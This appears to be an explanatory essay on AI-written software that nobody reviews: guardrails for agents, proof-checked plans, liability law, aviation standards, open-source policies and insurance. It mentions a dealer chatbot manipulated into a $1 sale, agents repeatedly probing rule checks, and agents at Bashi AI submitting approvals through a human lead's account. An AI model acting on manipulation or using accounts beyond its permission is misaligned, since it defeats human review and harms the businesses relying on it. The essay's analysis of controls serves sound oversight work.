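A rollback restores the old program, but it can't make a leaked password secret again, and it may not recover money the program has sent or deleted files that had no backup. Even an accurate monitor can't prevent such harm if it detects it a minute later.

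Hard rules can prevent an action before it happens. If the zip library has no access to the network, an attacker gains nothing by knowing the rule, and the rule causes no false alarms as long as the library never needs the network. Statistical and AI-based detectors can notice harm that nobody thought to forbid, but an attacker can try to stay below their thresholds or mislead the model. Defences for coding agents currently rely more on detectors than on hard rules. Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies and found that most defences depend on a model's judgement. They list enforceable limits on what agents may do among the unsolved research problems.

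In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026), a programming language designer, proposes blocking every agent action that has not been proved safe. Meijer argues that allowing an unsafe action is worse than blocking a safe one, since an agent whose plan is rejected can easily write another. Meijer contrasts this with courts, which presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

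In his design, the agent writes its whole plan as a program in a simple logical language before acting. A solver then searches for a way the plan could break a rule, and the plan runs only if there is none. One of his examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. A rule setting a minimum price would have blocked the sale. Another rule could forbid any path for information from the keyboard to the web. Because the solver covers every path through the plan, it can check some rules about information flow that Schneider's monitors can't.

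Somebody still has to write the right rules. Meijer also underestimates the risk of letting an agent retry without limit. An agent that keeps submitting plans until one passes is in effect searching for gaps in the rules, even without any harmful intent.

Developers can also make more actions reversible. An app can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or hold outgoing payments for a day. Unpacking a zip file is reversible too, because the zip library's output folder starts empty. The library has nothing there to overwrite, so if something goes wrong, the app can delete the folder and try again.

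## Who answers for software that nobody read?

When software does harm that nobody can undo, somebody has to bear the loss. A company that expects to pay for failures has a reason to gather evidence that its software works, even if no one there reads the code. Users may benefit from this without being able to judge the evidence. But the company has that reason only if victims can trace the harm to it, the law makes it pay, and it has the money.

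### The Stanford analysis

StrongDM's ban on humans writing or reviewing code prompted Stanford Law School's February 2026 analysis. Companies have traditionally answered for software through product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties, none of which was designed for code that no human has reviewed.

The analysis describes a problem with disclosure as well as uncertainty about who is liable. If a customer asked how a product was made, the company could truthfully answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it on imitations of the customer's services, and the satisfaction score was high enough. The customer could do little with this answer, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score and no audit method covers this way of working.

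Software companies still disclaim nearly all liability in their contracts, in much the same words they used when engineers reviewed every line. Stanford Law School suggests that a company confident in its software could instead offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction scores or the range of scenarios it tested. No company had done so at the time, partly because insurers had no category for such software and investors would have seen the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

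No major law was written for this way of making software, but two European Union laws apply to it because they place duties on whoever sells a product, however it was made. The analysis is therefore only partly right to conclude that no regulatory framework addresses it.

### What the EU requires of manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and devices that connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers must assess the security risks, release no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must also list at least the product's direct dependencies in a machine-readable file. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

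Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026 and covers older products too. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller one. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

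The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, but doesn't require a human to carry them out. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises legally non-binding guidance that the European Commission published in July. The Commission expects manufacturers to check whether new threats call for new tests, instead of repeating the old ones. AI agents could also make that check.

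The rules are stricter for products the act classes as important, including software that manages privileged access, such as StrongDM's. Makers of such software can assess their own products only if they follow officially recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them.

If someone publishes the zip library and makes no money from it, the act does not treat them as a manufacturer. The company that sells the email app must then exercise "due diligence" to ensure the library doesn't compromise the app's security. The act's introduction suggests checking that a component gets regular security updates, looking for it in vulnerability databases, and running extra tests. The Commission may also set up voluntary programmes for attesting the security of open-source software, and the company could then check those attestations too.

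An agent can't take on any of these duties. According to Orrick, the guidance assigns responsibility for free software to the people or organisations that publish it and control its releases. If an agent published the zip library on its own, whoever was running the agent would probably be responsible.

### Who has to pay

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on compensation for defective products and explicitly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law, and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

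Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, so a company can't escape liability by arguing that none of its employees saw the faulty code.

This answers part of the question the Stanford analysis left open. A European consumer can claim compensation from the company that made the product or sold it under its own name. That company is also liable for defective components it built in. Whether the company can recover the money from the provider of the AI model that wrote the code will probably depend on their contract.

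Proving a defect in code that nobody understands could be very hard, so the directive shifts some of the burden:

1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
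3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company needs evidence for that last step. A valid proof that the zip library writes only inside the chosen folder would give the email app's maker a strong reply to a customer who blamed the library for overwriting files elsewhere. A company that had kept no tests, proofs or records of its agents' work would have little to defend itself with, although it would also have little to disclose.

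The company can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence covers the whole period the company controls the product, which can include the time when it can still send updates. The defence will probably become harder to use as AI models get better at finding flaws.

But the directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used professionally are excluded. If a malicious archive made the email app overwrite files, a person who lost family photos could claim, but a company that lost business records could not. If the library sent someone's attachments to a stranger, the leak alone would not count as damage under the directive, though that person might be able to claim under data protection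 law.

### Disclaimers in the United States

A European company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability to an injured person. American companies have much more freedom. Nearly every US state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, which many courts apply to packaged software. These rules imply a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but a seller can usually remove it by selling the product "as is". A contract can also limit the damages the seller owes.

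A bug in Timberline's software caused M. A. Mortenson, a construction company, to bid about $1.95 million too low for a project. Timberline's licence limited compensation to the price of the software. In 2000, Washington State's Supreme Court enforced that limit, even though Timberline had known of the bug.

These limits are weaker when people get hurt. The code presumes it is unfair to exclude compensation for injuries from consumer goods, and companies may still be liable for negligence. The lack of a review might help a claimant show that a company was careless, but the code's warranty rules don't require a human to read software before it is sold.

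### Software for aircraft

Regulators are much stricter about aircraft software. DO-178C, the main standard, sets objectives that depend on how much harm a failure could do. Some objectives require independence, meaning that the person who checks the work must not be the person who produced it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
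| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At levels A and B, somebody independent has to verify that the source code meets its detailed requirements. People usually do this by reading the code, but the standard also accepts a tool that does an equivalent check. If nobody will check the tool's output, its users must first show that the tool is reliable enough, a process called tool qualification. Qualification would be hard for an AI reviewer that misses many bugs, and probably easier for a small proof checker.

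A supplement called DO-333 lets companies use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus, for example, replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs when it developed software for the A380. Companies still have to test the finished program on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about the source code can't reveal every problem with the hardware.

So even this standard doesn't require a human to read every line. But a company that skips human review has to achieve what it did by other means, and convince a regulator that the substitute works. Most other software has no such regulator.

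### What open-source projects require

Some open-source projects refuse AI-written code. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned it in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The QEMU project, which develops a program that simulates computers, did the same in June 2025, arguing that contributors could not be sure they had the right to submit such code.

The Linux kernel project accepts AI-generated code if a human takes responsibility for it. Contributors have long added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. The human who submits the code must take full responsibility for it. Unlike the European laws, the kernel's rules also require that person to review everything the AI generated.

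Under the Linux project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should disclose which tools they used, which parts of the contribution those tools affected, and how they tested the result. They must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers may ask for an explanation or extra tests, or reject the contribution outright.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel's policy on AI assistants followed a 2025 meeting at which the maintainers agreed on human accountability. Sasha Levin offered to write the policy down but didn't promise to enforce it. Enforcement has been uneven. *coding-assistants* (Corbet, 2026) mentions that at least one maintainer removes the "Assisted-by" tags, which disclose AI use, before accepting changes.

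Corbet was presenting a proposal by another developer, Christian Brauner, to shorten these tags to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) instead of naming the model. Brauner argued that the names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. But removing them would make it harder to find other code by a model that turned out to make a particular mistake.

Other projects have adopted rules like the kernel's. Fedora's October 2025 policy allows AI assistance but holds the contributor accountable for the result. LLVM, the compiler project, requires contributors to read and review AI-written code before asking others to review it.

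### When a signature is only a formality

A person can sign for code without understanding it, and nobody may notice until it fails. At Bashi AI, agents even submitted approvals through the technical lead's account. The kernel's rules reduce this risk, because a maintainer can question the contributor and reject the change if the answers are poor. But questioning contributors takes up maintainers' already scarce time.

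An open-source contributor also has little money at stake. The kernel's licence disclaims all warranties, so "full responsibility" mainly means that a careless contributor may lose the maintainers' trust. Losing that trust may matter a lot to someone who has worked on Linux for ten years and hardly at all to someone who sends one AI-written change.

The kernel's rules require evidence as well as a name. An AI that finds a nontrivial bug should try to reproduce the failure, write a fix and test it. It must also state what it could not test, and must never send the report itself. Maintainers can check this evidence even if they don't know the contributor.

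### How liability could lead to better evidence

A company that is liable for a software failure loses money whether or not anyone understood the code. Suppose a flaw in the email app has a 2% chance per year of causing €10 million in damage, and a proof would reduce that chance to 0.5%. The proof would prevent an average of €150,000 in damage a year (1.5% of €10 million). If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would be worth spending up to that much a year on the proof.

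In practice, companies pay for much less than the full damage. If victims can trace only half the damage to the company, and the law makes it pay for only a fifth of that, the proof is worth €15,000 a year to the company. It is worth the same to a company that has to pay for all the damage but has only €1 million to lose. This matters for software factories, because a team of three can now make software that a great many people use.

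Liability could also have bad effects. Since courts can order companies to disclose evidence, some companies may keep fewer records of what their agents did. Others may pay for whatever looks best in court, such as a manager's signature on every change, even if more tests would prevent more harm.

### Insurers and courts

Insurance could help with some of these problems, because an insurer can pay for damage that would bankrupt a small company and can charge less to companies with better evidence. Insurers already ask about security before they sell cover. In 2022, Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had falsely stated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The two sides agreed to cancel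 the policy. An insurer could also ask whether a company rebuilds its packages independently or stops agents from approving their own changes.

But insurers need to know how often failures happen and what they cost. They also prefer customers whose losses are independent, but one model may put the same flaw into thousands of products. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed how large a shared loss can be. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the failure cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Some insurers may choose not to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude damage from generative AI.

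No published insurance figures seem to separate software that no human reviewed from other software, and no court seems to have decided who pays when unreviewed software fails. The closest large case is probably Delta Air Lines' lawsuit over the CrowdStrike failure. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said the companies' contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which might allow damages above that limit. The judge noted Delta's argument that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. If courts continue to reason this way, companies that stop reading their code will need good records of how they tested it.
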